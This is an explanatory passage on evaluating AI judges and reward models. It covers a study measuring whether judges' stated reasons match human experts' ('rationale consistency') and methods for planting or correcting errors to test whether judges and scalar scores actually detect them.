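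Even human annotators don't always agree on where a run went wrong. Their agreement on the step was 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Of the 2,518 runs in the wider study, 588 failed without one decisive mistake, and 343 succeeded despite a marked one. A check that looks for the first error would miss those failures and might raise unnecessary alarms about those successes.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

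A generative judge writes out its reasons, so a developer can check whether they mention the wrong dose. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, 2026) measured how often judges' reasons match those of human experts. They used GPT-5 to split each human explanation in the HelpSteer3 preference data into separate points, such as "Response A exceeds 100 characters". Each judge listed its reasons before giving a verdict, and another language model matched the two lists. Each reason could match only one human point, so a judge couldn't get credit several times for one vague complaint.

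The resulting measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the human points that the judge also found. In one example, the user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the second response, mainly because the first exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second response, but it praised the emoji and a heading that claimed to respect the limit, and matched none of the four human points. The larger o3 reached the same verdict, but it counted the characters and matched three of the four points.

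The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. The overall accuracy of o3-mini was similar to o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. A judge can therefore agree with people about which response is better without identifying what was wrong with the other one.

Training a Qwen3 judge on verdicts alone lowered its rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge only for giving a correct verdict with matching reasons, consistency rose to 0.37. Accuracy on JudgeBench also improved, from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller of two judges and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger.

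A low score doesn't always mean bad reasoning. A judge gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the human experts missed, and people may skim the later parts of a long response. Each judge could also give only a fixed number of reasons, for example five. Some explanations had seven points, so a judge with five reasons could match at most 71% of them.

A high score doesn't prove that the stated reasons led to the verdict, because a judge can reach a verdict first and generate good reasons for it afterwards. To test whether a stated reason affected the verdict, a developer can correct the flaw that the judge named and run the judge again. If the judge rejected an answer for an incorrect dose and still rejects the corrected answer by the same margin but gives a new reason, the dose probably wasn't decisive.

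Most of the effort goes into writing the reference reasons, which a person has to do. Matching them is easy to automate. Two very different language models gave almost identical consistency scores when they did the matching.

### Using a critique to test a scalar score

A scalar reward model outputs a score without reasons, so a developer can use a judge to find errors to test. The judge lists the errors in a response and quotes each faulty passage. After confirming that the errors are real, the developer corrects them one at a time and scores each version with the scalar model. If correcting an error, such as a wrong dose, changes the score no more than a harmless rewording does, the score doesn't reflect that error.

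If the judge finds nothing wrong in the middle, the developer learns much less, because judges miss errors there too. In the needle test, GPT-4o was weakest in the middle of a response, while the scalar model did best near the end. Both could easily overlook the same mistake at token 450, and the developer could then mistake their agreement for confirmation that the middle has no errors.

A developer can plant known errors to learn how much to trust the judge when it reports none. Suppose the developer plants one error in the middle third of each of 20 other answers and the judge finds 12. The judge then misses about 40% of such errors, with a margin of error of roughly 21 percentage points either way, so if it reports no error in the middle of a new answer, that is weak evidence that the text there is sound. The judge might find more errors if it is given one section at a time, along with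 the text before it, and the developer can test this on the same 20 answers.
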